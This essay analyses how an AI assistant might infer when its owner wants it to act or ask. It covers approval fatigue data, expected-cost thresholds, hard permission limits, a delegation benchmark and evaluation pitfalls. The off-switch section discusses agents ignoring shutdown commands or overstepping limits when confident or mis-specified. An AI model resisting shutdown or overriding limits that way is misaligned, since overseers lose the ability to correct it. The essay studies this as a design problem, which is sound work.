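Suppose the owner has approved 97 of 100 requests. She may have read them all and wanted 97. Or she may have approved 90 without looking, read the other ten, and wanted seven of those. Or she may have approved 97 without looking and refused the only three she read. If she approves a share *r* of requests unread and wants a share *a* of the rest, her approval rate is

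*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*,

which is 0.97 in all three cases. If the requests she didn't read were similar to those she did, she wanted 97 of the hundred actions in the first case, 70 in the second and none in the third. Another thousand requests approved at the same rate would fit all three explanations equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every situation, and a planner and reward function fit her if *p*(*R*) = π.

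For any policy a person follows and any reward function that might describe what she wants, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Watching her for longer can't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. They then describe three absurd pairs that fit any behaviour:

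- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does, and she does it perfectly.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always picks the option she wants least.

A programmer could build each pair by adding a few instructions to a description of the owner's behaviour. No pair that fits her behaviour can be much simpler than that description, because applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the behaviour. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. An assistant that accepted the second pair would preserve all its owner's mistakes, and one that accepted the third would work against her.

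Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that any pair people would find reasonable is more complex than these. A reasonable pair would have to specify the strength of every bias, such as how far the digits of a social security number shift the price someone will pay for a keyboard. It would also have to settle which choices count as mistakes, and people disagree about that.

This part of the argument is open to question, because a detailed account of what someone wants and how she errs might be the shortest one that generates her behaviour, even if it is very long. If so, a preference for simplicity would not count against it.

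A separate result doesn't depend on the conjecture. One can reverse both the wants and the planner in any pair that fits the owner's behaviour, so that she wants the opposite of what she seemed to want and always pursues the opposite of what she wants. The behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. Suppose reversing both takes three extra bits, and the assistant halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. The reversed explanation would then start out one-eighth as likely as the original, and nothing the owner did could change that ratio. Between the two, that would leave a one-in-nine chance that she wants the opposite of everything she seems to want, which would be far too high for an assistant with access to her bank account.

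### What modest assumptions buy

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share some assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would make it possible to work out the rest.

A household assistant could start by assuming that its owner is more likely to approve an action she wants than one she doesn't. This assumption rules out the reversed explanation. But it doesn't specify how much more likely she is to approve, so the assistant still can't distinguish among the three explanations of the 97 approvals.

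A stronger assumption, called noisy rationality, lets us estimate how much a person values approving over refusing from how often they approve. Under this assumption, people choose an option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. If refusing has a value of 0 and approving a value of *v*, the probability of approval is *e*^*v* / (1 + *e*^*v*). An approval rate of 97 per cent therefore implies that *v* is about 3.5.

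If the owner approved 90 requests unread and wanted seven of the ten she read, this estimate is badly wrong. Among the requests she read, the approval rate was 70 per cent, which implies a value of only 0.85. The model overestimates how much she likes the requests because it treats her mistakes as random, whereas her carelessness only produces approvals. More data would make the assistant more confident in the wrong figure. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that a wrong model of what a person wants can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

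Someone also has to decide what to assume about approvals, and the owner's choices alone can't show whether that assumption is right. A company that earns more when its agents do more has a reason to assume that approvals are sincere. But an assistant that dismissed every approval as a reflex would keep asking an owner who had already made up her mind.

It can help to know how a person reached a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his are better. The call fits both explanations, but they would be easy to tell apart if one could see how she estimated her chances and used the estimate.

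The assistant can't see its owner's reasoning, but it can record whether she opened the invoice and how long she looked at it. It still has to make assumptions, although the assumption that nobody can read a two-year contract in two seconds is easier to defend than one about whether she wanted the contract.

### Approval rates in practice

The AI company Anthropic has published figures on how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. The company was measuring its own product and often used its own model to classify the data.

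According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

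In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly.

There are at least four ways to read these figures: trust, fatigue, selection and a new way of supervising.

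Users may approve more because the agent has earned their trust. Automatic approval increased gradually, as one would expect if people were learning from experience. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Users may also approve requests without examining them because there are so many, a habit called approval fatigue. The best evidence comes from an experiment reported in the August announcement. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session, but about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

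The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Part of the fall may also have occurred because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. But Salerno and colleagues found a similar tendency in ordinary work, where 33.6 per cent of practitioners said they had become less careful about requests over time.

Fatigue could explain some of the automatic approval too. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had turned approval requests off altogether. The paper argues that they accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Someone who does this prefers the risk to the interruptions, but may still object to many of the agent's actions.

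A third explanation is selection, which doesn't require anyone's habits to have changed. The figures on automatic approval cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been willing to let it run from the start, while those who disliked its work probably stopped using it.

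*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 203 developers, gives this explanation some support. The autonomy developers gave their agents differed more from one developer to another than from one activity to another. However, a one-time survey can't show whether the developers who gave more autonomy had always done so. Anthropic could test this by checking how often its heaviest users chose automatic approval in their first 50 sessions.

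Anthropic favours the fourth reading, that experienced users supervise differently. They let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong, instead of checking every step in advance. The higher rejection rate for plans fits this reading, because people may care more about what the agent sets out to do than about each step. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions, also fits it. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

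Wu, Wermke and colleagues also found that 61 per cent of developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A quick approval is therefore poor evidence that someone is careless in general. But reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent can read a password file without leaving a trace in the code.

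The increase in interruptions is weaker support for this fourth reading than it first appears. Users have less need to interrupt an agent that keeps stopping for approval, and experienced users may take on harder tasks. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help. Many interruptions therefore had nothing to do with overreach. The figures also can't show how many people were watching during the turns they didn't interrupt.

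All four explanations are probably true of some users. The experiment makes it hard to treat approvals late in a long session as considered decisions, but it doesn't explain why experienced users turn on automatic approval. If a household assistant's owner approves requests out of trust, the assistant may be able to do more without asking. If she approves them out of fatigue, her approvals show only that it asks too often. If the pattern comes from selection, the assistant can't use it to predict how her own limits will change. And if she now prefers to supervise by watching, the assistant can do more alone only where she can see a mistake in time to correct it. She can't check and undo a condolence message the way a programmer can run tests and restore an earlier version of a file.

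### How much one answer should count

The assistant can allow for careless approvals by comparing how often its owner approves actions she wants with how often she approves actions she doesn't want. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that she wants it to pay an invoice, and that she approves 99 per cent of wanted actions and 90 per cent of unwanted ones. By Bayes's rule,

odds after the answer = odds before × likelihood ratio,

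where the likelihood ratio is the probability of her answer if she wants the action, divided by its probability if she doesn't. The odds start at 4 to 1.

- If she approves, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1. The odds rise to 4.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 81 per cent.
- If she denies the request, the ratio is 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.1. The odds fall to 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 29 per cent.

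One denial therefore outweighs about 24 approvals of the same kind of payment. This holds only if each approval is a separate piece of evidence. If she approves ten requests in a minute without reading them, the last nine approvals add almost nothing to the first.

This owner would approve 97.2 per cent of all such requests, almost the same as the overall rate for Claude Code. One therefore can't tell from a 97 per cent approval rate alone whether approvals carry hardly any information or come from a careful owner whose assistant almost always proposes things she wants.

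If she read more carefully and approved only 20 per cent of unwanted actions, an approval would raise the assistant's confidence from 80 to 95 per cent, and a denial would lower it to 5 per cent. Her answer would reduce the assistant's uncertainty by 0.44 bits on average, compared with 0.03 bits for the careless owner's. The assistant would learn more from a few answers that she has time to consider than from dozens that she gives in a hurry.

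To make this calculation, the assistant needs to know how often its owner approves actions she doesn't want, which it can't work out from her approvals alone. The experiment with paid testers avoided this problem by using commands that almost anyone should refuse, and the testers approved 86.4 per cent of them. With that figure in place of 90 per cent, an approval would raise the assistant's confidence from 80 to only 82 per cent.

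Approvals are even less useful for finding out whether the assistant could make the payment without asking than for finding out whether the aunt wants it. She would approve every birthday present whether or not she wanted to be asked, so the likelihood ratio between "ask and then act" and "act and report" is 1, however many approvals she gives. To tell these levels apart, the assistant needs to observe something she would do at one level but not at the other.

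### Denials, edits and other signals

Approvals aren't the only evidence an assistant gets from its owner's behaviour.

| What she does | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a request | She had no strong objection that she noticed | Habit, haste or a misunderstanding |
| Denies a request | Something about it was wrong | A bad moment, or one detail |
| Edits a draft before approving it | She read it and wanted something similar | She enjoys rewriting |
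| Reverses an action | She was unhappy with the result | Her plans changed afterwards |
| Interrupts the agent | She was watching and wanted a change | She had a fact to add, or it was slow |
| Changes a setting | She has a view about being asked | She wanted fewer requests, or misjudged the setting's scope |

A denial is strong evidence that she objected to something, but the assistant may not know what. If she refuses a £60 taxi to the airport, the assistant might book a £55 one from another firm when she meant to take the train. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people distinguish between refusing a single action ("not this taxi") and ruling out a whole approach ("no taxis").

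Edits are particularly useful because they show that she noticed and understood the request, and what she would have preferred. If she changes "I'd love to come" to "I'll try to come", she wants the assistant to reply but not to commit her. If she rewrites most messages to clients and hardly any to tradesmen, the assistant has good reason to treat the two groups differently. A draft that she sends unchanged is weaker evidence, since she may not have read it.

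Reversing an agent's action takes effort, so a person who does it is usually dissatisfied. But she reverses it after seeing the result, and how far the agent may act without asking depends on what she would have accepted beforehand. If she returns a coat because the weather turned warm, the agent did not necessarily overreach by buying it. The absence of a reversal also doesn't show that she was content, because she may not know about the purchase or may be unable to undo it.

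A changed setting can help distinguish "ask and then act" from "act and report", because it is about whether the agent should ask. But people often loosen settings to avoid requests. In the August figures, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Many of their standing rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, which in practice permits almost anything. Some of these users may have thought they were allowing only one tool. An owner could make a similar mistake by allowing all purchases from her supermarket and forgetting that it also sells gift cards.

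Tightening a setting takes more of her time, so fatigue can't explain why she would do it, as it could if she loosened one. If she lets the assistant pay bills alone for a month and then tells it to start asking again, she has tried both arrangements and chosen the one with more interruptions. She may be reacting to a single bad payment, and she may loosen the setting again later. But for now, her instruction is better evidence that she wants to be asked about bills than any number of approvals would be.

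## When an uncertain agent should act and when it should ask

An assistant will often be unsure whether its owner would want it to act without asking, even after it has learned all it can from her approvals, denials and edits. It then has to weigh the harm of an unwanted action against the nuisance of an unnecessary question.

### The basic rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats when to act and when to ask as a problem of expected utility. Its example is LookOut, a program that ran inside Microsoft's mail and calendar software. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to arrange a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask whether they wanted help, or fill in an appointment without asking. Horvitz gave each option one value if the user wanted help and another if they didn't, and weighted the two by their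 probabilities. The program should choose the option with the highest total.

A simpler version needs only three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that an action is within the owner's latitude, *C* the cost of overreach and *k* the cost of asking. Suppose also that asking always stops an action she doesn't want. Acting alone then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and asking costs *k*, so the assistant should act alone when

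(1 − *p*)*C* < *k*,

or, equivalently, when *p* is above 1 − *k*/*C*.

Suppose one interruption counts as one unit of harm, so that *k* = 1. If wrongly accepting a client's lunch invitation is as bad as 20 interruptions, the assistant needs to be more than 95 per cent sure before it accepts without asking. If wrongly locking up the user's savings is as bad as 1,000 interruptions, it needs to be more than 99.9 per cent sure. The assistant could hardly ever justify that much confidence. It would need a record of about 3,000 similar decisions without a mistake just to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it errs less than once in 1,000. For actions with very high stakes, the rule therefore amounts to always asking.

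The probability *p* is not the chance that she would approve if asked. For the aunt's birthday presents, *p* is close to 0.

The assistant can also leave a matter alone. If the owner would pay 50p to avoid an interruption and a different washing powder would save her 40p, the assistant shouldn't raise the subject. Horvitz's full model therefore has two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the first, asks between the two, and acts above the second.

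These harms vary with the circumstances. If the owner is giving a presentation, an interruption might be five times as harmful as usual, and the threshold for the lunch invitation would fall from 95 to 75 per cent. The owner should worry about a rule that makes an assistant more likely to act without asking whenever she is busy, and often the assistant could wait instead. LookOut delayed its offers of help, and waited longer after a long message because people took longer to read it. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it and did nothing.

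LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly. A user who did this would reveal how she weighs the two kinds of mistake against each other. For example, if she told her assistant to act alone only when it was at least 98 per cent sure, she would be treating one case of overreach as being as bad as 50 interruptions.

### When asking doesn't catch the mistake

In practice, people approve some actions they don't want. Suppose the owner catches only a fraction *d* of them. Asking then costs *k* plus the expected harm from the ones she misses, (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*C*. The assistant should act alone when

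(1 − *p*)*dC* < *k*.

If she catches one unwanted action in ten, the threshold for the lunch invitation falls from 95 to 50 per cent. Anthropic's paid testers caught only slightly more than one in ten.

An owner's careless reading does not justify an assistant doing more alone. The inequality compares only two options, and both are bad when *d* is low. The table shows the expected loss from four options for an action that is 60 per cent likely to be within her latitude, where a mistake means a loss of 20.

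| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act alone | 0.4 × 20 = 8.0 |
| Ask, when she catches 10% of unwanted actions | 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 20 = 8.2 |
| Ask, when she catches 90% of unwanted actions | 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8 |
| Act alone in a way that costs only 2 to undo | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |

Acting alone saves 0.2 compared with asking a question she barely reads. A question she reads properly saves more than 6, and a reversible step saves more than 7. The extended rule also gives companies a bad incentive, because confusing questions from their assistant would lower *d* and so appear to justify letting the assistant do more.

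The assistant can raise *d* by asking fewer questions and by stating consequences, such as the total price of a two-year contract instead of the first instalment. It can lower *C* by holding a seat for a day instead of buying it, or by saving a reply as a draft, but it has to report such steps in time for the user to reverse them. Horvitz recommended that a program do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. For example, if LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose.

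Some of the harm of overreach doesn't depend on *d*, because people can mind that an agent bypassed them even if they like the result. If *B* is this part of the cost and *M* is the material loss, asking prevents all of *B* but only a fraction *d* of *M*. The condition for acting alone becomes

(1 − *p*)(*B* + *dM*) < *k*.

If *B* is 5 and *M* is 15, the total is still 20, but the threshold at *d* = 0.1 rises from 50 to 85 per cent. In the aunt's case, nearly all the cost is *B*.

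There is some evidence that this kind of harm is real and lasts. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that start work nobody has requested. It distinguishes three depths of intervention: preparing material, suggesting something for review, and acting without further confirmation. In a study with 30 participants, trust fell sharply after an agent intervened once at a depth the participant didn't prefer, even though it did the task correctly. Returning to the preferred depth didn't necessarily restore trust. Participants responded to scenarios, so the effect may be larger or smaller when people use real agents.

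### Costs and limits

So far, overreach carries a penalty that a large enough benefit could outweigh. Suppose a bank offers a bonus for moving savings by midnight, and the owner's phone is off. If the assistant values the bonus as much as avoiding 5,000 interruptions and sets the penalty for overreach at 1,000, it will move the money even if it is certain that the owner forbids this. If the penalty is raised to 10,000, a bigger bonus will still outweigh it. A limit removes the option before the assistant compares the others.

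Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, built such limits into a framework for agents that decide for themselves when to offer help. They argue that authorisation "cannot be only a soft penalty". An action has to pass two tests before the agent considers its benefits:

- The user has authorised it. A permission ledger records which actions she allows, on what, for what purpose and until when.
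- The probability that it causes a severe loss is below a fixed ceiling.

The agent chooses the action with the best balance of benefits and drawbacks from those that pass both tests. The drawbacks include interruptions, questions, mistakes and loss of privacy. The agent never needs permission to stay silent, and it may be able to ask for authorisation it doesn't have.

A limit is useful because it doesn't rely on the assistant's estimate of the benefit. An assistant that considers hundreds of possible actions will overestimate the benefit of some of them, and those are the ones most likely to seem worth breaking a rule for. However, a limit will sometimes make the owner miss a real bonus. The second test protects the owner less than the first, because the assistant estimates the probability of a severe loss and may get it wrong.

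In this framework, only verified consent, a verified change of scope or a verified withdrawal of consent can alter the ledger. An agent may infer that its owner would grant permission, but the inference doesn't count as permission. An assistant whose owner had written nothing down could therefore do very little on its own, even if it had learned her limits well.

The agent could still use what it has learned to decide which permissions to request. After the user has approved declining a dozen clashing meetings, it might ask whether it may decline such meetings without asking from now on. If she says yes, the permission goes in the ledger, and the learned model helps the agent recognise the meetings she would still want to hear about. This takes more effort from her than pure inference, but she knows what she has allowed and can withdraw it.

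Oh and colleagues treat trust more as something to trade off against other goals. They score an agent's design on task capability, timing and trust, then take a weighted sum, so a design that completes more useful tasks can make up for a lower trust score. The formula ranks whole designs, not individual actions, so a designer could still add firm limits. But a designer who maximised only the total might choose an agent that gets more done and oversteps more often.

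*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a much simpler rule for AI delegates that negotiate on people's behalf. A delegate would question its principal at the start, then consult her again when a matter is important enough and the delegate isn't confident that it can model her views faithfully. If she were selling her car, it might settle the collection time alone but consult her if the buyer offered a motorcycle in part exchange.

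The delegate asks only when both conditions hold, so this rule differs from one based on expected loss. Suppose the delegate counts anything above 95 per cent as confident. If it is 99 per cent sure about a matter where a mistake would be as bad as 1,000 interruptions, it won't ask, although the expected loss from acting alone equals 10 interruptions and asking would cause only one. If the required confidence rose with importance, the two rules would lead to much the same decisions. Forethought only sketches the rule and sets no figures. The rule's main attraction is that a person could understand it and check whether the delegate had followed it.

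### The off-switch game

Forethought's delegate goes back to its principal because its designers built it to. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examined whether an agent's own aims could give it a reason to let a person stop it. Their argument has four premises:

1. The agent's only aim is to do what is best for the person.
2. It doesn't know whether the action it has in mind would benefit or harm her.
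3. She will allow the action if it benefits her and stop it if it harms her.
4. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait.

Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is better if the agent thinks benefit and harm are both possible.

For example, an assistant might estimate a 60 per cent chance that a hotel booking would be worth £40 to the assistant's owner and a 40 per cent chance that it would cost her £30. Booking at once has an expected value of £12 (0.6 × £40 − 0.4 × £30), and doing nothing has a value of zero. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of £24 (0.6 × £40), because she will allow the booking only if it is good. In the earlier rule, this is the case where questions are free (*k* = 0) and she catches every mistake (*d* = 1).

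According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the result holds only if the agent's uncertainty is calibrated and the agent treats the person's interventions as sufficiently rational signals of what she wants. Critics have questioned both conditions.

The person may make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The table shows how much error is tolerable in the hotel example, assuming the owner is as likely to stop a good booking as to allow a bad one.

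| Chance that the booking is good | Value of booking at once | Value of waiting if she makes no errors | Error rate above which booking at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £12.00 | £24.00 | 33% |
| 95% | £36.50 | £38.00 | 3.8% |
| 99% | £39.30 | £39.60 | 0.8% |

An assistant that is 60 per cent sure that an action is right should defer to an owner who is wrong a quarter of the time, but one that is 99 per cent sure should defer only to an owner who is almost never wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

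Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, show that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on her inferred preferences can do better than one that follows her literal orders. But it performs worse if it is wrong about which features she cares about or how rational she is. They suggest that robots should sometimes depart from orders but "err on the side of obedience".

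The person may also know less than the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that an agent with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational human. For example, a household assistant that has read its owner's correspondence might expect her to refuse a flight only because she has forgotten what the trip is for. The assistant could simply remind her when it asks. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it will learn what people actually prefer.

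Another objection is that the agent's model may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the broader approach behind the game, in which an agent pursues a person's goals while learning what they are. If a programming error reverses the sign of part of the agent's model of the person's values, the agent may ignore a command to shut down. The paper argues that other errors could have the same effect, and that fixing only some of them would not protect against the rest. An assistant whose model left out privacy could be 99.9 per cent sure that its owner wouldn't mind it sending her home address to a stranger, and so would not ask first.

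Finally, an agent has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. In the hotel example, when the agent is 60 per cent confident, waiting is worth £12 more than acting, but at 99 per cent it is worth only 30p more. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when people sometimes make mistakes, the agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent unsure what people value may do better to learn by observing them than to let them switch it off, and that once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer.

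An agent that has learned correctly no longer needs supervision, but an agent that has become certain of something false has no more reason to defer than one that is right, and its owner may be unable to tell them apart. Designers can't solve this problem by making an agent permanently doubtful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty makes an agent less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

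The game has a more basic limitation as a model of latitude, because an action has the same value whether the agent takes it at once or waits for permission. An agent that had learned the aunt's taste perfectly would therefore stop asking her about presents, even if she wanted to be asked.

A limit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's doubt. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a proposal by Nayebi that uses lexicographic utilities, which rank aims in strict order, so that an agent considers a lower aim only when its options tie on every higher one. If "don't send presents without asking" came first, the agent wouldn't send one without asking, however confident it was about the aunt's taste.

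### How models decide between acting and asking

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on when to act and when to ask. Each of its 156 invented scenarios contains an instruction, some background and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse.

Most benchmarks don't distinguish asking for facts from asking for permission. If someone tells an assistant to archive the final report and two files have that name, it needs her to say which one she means. If she tells it to tidy her downloads folder, it may have all the relevant facts and still need her permission to delete a file permanently.

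A follow-up experiment shows why an assistant should distinguish between the two. The models tried to complete tasks with simulated tools, and whenever one asked a question, it received the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models then acted 97.5 per cent of the time after simple permission questions. The rate was 75 per cent when a question mixed permission with a request for information, 65 per cent when it offered an alternative, and 33.3 per cent when it was about timing, as in "Shall I do it now or on Friday?", which "yes" does not answer.

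Three computer-science students labelled every scenario. At least two agreed on 149 scenarios, but all three agreed on only 79, so their majority view is a rough guide to what people want and can't be used to determine how much latitude a particular owner would give an agent.

Pochampally included 48 matched pairs of scenarios to find out what the models were responding to. The scenarios in each pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, or whether other people will see it. For example, a proposed calendar change follows an instruction either to move the meeting or to look for clashes and report them.

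Pochampally also wrote a three-line keyword rule. Under it, an agent requests information if the scenario contains one of 15 phrases about missing facts, asks permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule matched the students' majority answer 69.1 per cent of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, or 19 per cent, while the models' rate of acting moved in the expected direction in 46 to 71 per cent of pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Even so, the result shows that high agreement doesn't prove that an agent notices what matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, yet raising the stakes didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs that tested this.

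The models' decisions depended most on whether the user had requested the action. When the user hadn't, their rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The share of students' answers in favour of acting fell less, from 81 to 53 per cent. Making an action irreversible reduced the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65. Visibility made little difference. The figures for stakes and reversibility are less certain, because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed.

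The wording of the question also mattered. Pochampally put 48 of the scenarios to each model in five formats that kept the meaning but, for instance, reordered or removed the options. The models then had to carry out the same scenarios as tasks, using tools. The table shows the results in per cent, except for the format shift, which is the largest change in a model's rate of acting, in percentage points.

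| Model | Agreement with students | Largest format shift | Asked permission when judging | Asked the user when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4 | 23.8 | 47.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9 | 17.1 | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7 | 11.7 | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5 | 4.2 | 23.3 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4 | 30.0 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0 | 8.3 | 24.6 | 14.6 |
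| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7 | 17.5 | 23.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5 | 47.5 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6 | 52.5 | 10.0 | 0.4 |

Every model asked less often when doing a task than when judging a proposed action. The two models that asked most often when judging were among those that asked least often when acting. An owner who tested her assistant by describing situations and asking what it would do could therefore overestimate its caution.

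The experiment doesn't show what caused the drop. When the models acted, they saw no proposed action and no mention of permission, and they had to construct an action themselves. Any of these differences might be responsible. If the missing mention of permission is the main cause, a designer could add a separate check before each action, in which a model sees the exact step and decides whether the user has authorised it. That check might do little if the drop has another cause.

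Three of the models also took tests in which a written policy determined the right answer, and they averaged between 97.3 and 100 per cent across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six of their errors were unnecessary questions. This supports turning what an assistant has learned about its owner into explicit rules, at least for the decisions where a mistake would do most harm. The owner would still have to rely on the assistant's judgement in cases the rules don't settle, where the models' answers depended heavily on how the question was put.

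## Checking the inferred model against later behaviour

An owner needs evidence that her assistant has learned her limits correctly before she lets it act on them. The obvious test is to have the model predict decisions of hers that it hasn't seen, but someone first has to choose which of her decisions count as the right answer.

### Which verdict to predict

Suppose the assistant proposes household orders at eleven at night, and the owner approves nearly all of them. On Sunday mornings she reviews the week's orders and says the assistant should have held the late ones until the next day. One model might predict her late-night answers almost perfectly, and another might predict what she says on Sundays. The two models would disagree about most late orders, so each would do badly if tested on the behaviour the other predicts.

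*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* raises the same question about attitudes to risk. An agent acting for a user could do what she would do herself, or what she thinks in advance she should do. The report suggests that the right choice may depend on the context and the agent's role.

Neither her late-night approvals nor her Sunday verdicts quite show how much latitude she wants to give the assistant. The approvals don't show whether she wanted to be asked, and the Sunday verdicts come after the parcels have arrived. It would be better to ask her on a quiet afternoon whether the assistant may place late orders alone, and to test the model against her answer. The designer should choose the standard before seeing the results, because otherwise they can report whichever score looks better.

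### Testing on later decisions

Randomly splitting 200 recorded decisions into 150 for fitting and 50 for testing gives the model an easier task than the assistant will face.

Decisions come in clusters. If the owner redecorates a bedroom in March and approves 24 purchases of paint and brushes, a random split puts about 18 of them in the group used to infer the model and six in the group used to check it. The model can get those six right just by recognising the paint shop. Cui and colleagues also warn that a user's authorisation decisions may be correlated.

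A random split also lets the model learn from decisions made after the ones it is tested on, which a working assistant can never do. Suppose a fraud in May makes the owner much stricter. If some of her June decisions are among the 150, the model already has evidence of the change when it predicts the rest of June.

A stricter test is to fit the model to the decisions from January to September, freeze it, and have it predict those from October to December. The model then has to handle new shops, new people and any changes of mind. The score can still overstate the model's accuracy if the later decisions are mostly repeat grocery orders, so it helps to report results separately for cases unlike any earlier one. The accuracy figures from Wu and colleagues and from the shopping study by Shimizu and colleagues come from cases that people judged for research, not from months of using an agent.

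Even later decisions become a less reliable test if the developer keeps reusing them. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model on the same 50 decisions, where each version is right 80 per cent of the time in the long run and their errors are unrelated. The best version will probably score about 90 per cent through luck. Real versions tend to make similar errors, which reduces the inflation, but the version with the highest score still needs to be tested on fresh decisions.

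### Rare refusals

If an owner approves 970 of 1,000 requests, a model that always predicts approval is 97 per cent accurate and catches none of the 30 refusals. A second model catches 24 of them but stops 50 actions that the owner would have approved.

| Model | Refusals caught (of 30) | Wanted actions stopped (of 970) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts approval | 0 | 0 | 97.0% |
| Tries to spot refusals | 24 | 50 | 94.4% |

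The second model makes 56 errors and the first makes 30, but the second is more useful if an unwanted action is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary question. Suppose the assistant asks whenever the model predicts a refusal and otherwise acts. Let *C* be the harm of an unwanted action and *k* the nuisance of an unnecessary question. The first model's errors lead to 30 unwanted actions, for a total harm of 30*C*. The second model's errors lead to 6 unwanted actions and 50 unnecessary questions, for a total of 6*C* + 50*k*, which is smaller whenever 24*C* is more than 50*k*.

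High accuracy can be misleading when the important outcome is rare. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on selecting medical students, describes a hypothetical group in which 2 per cent face disciplinary problems over five years. Predicting no problems for anyone would be 98 per cent accurate.

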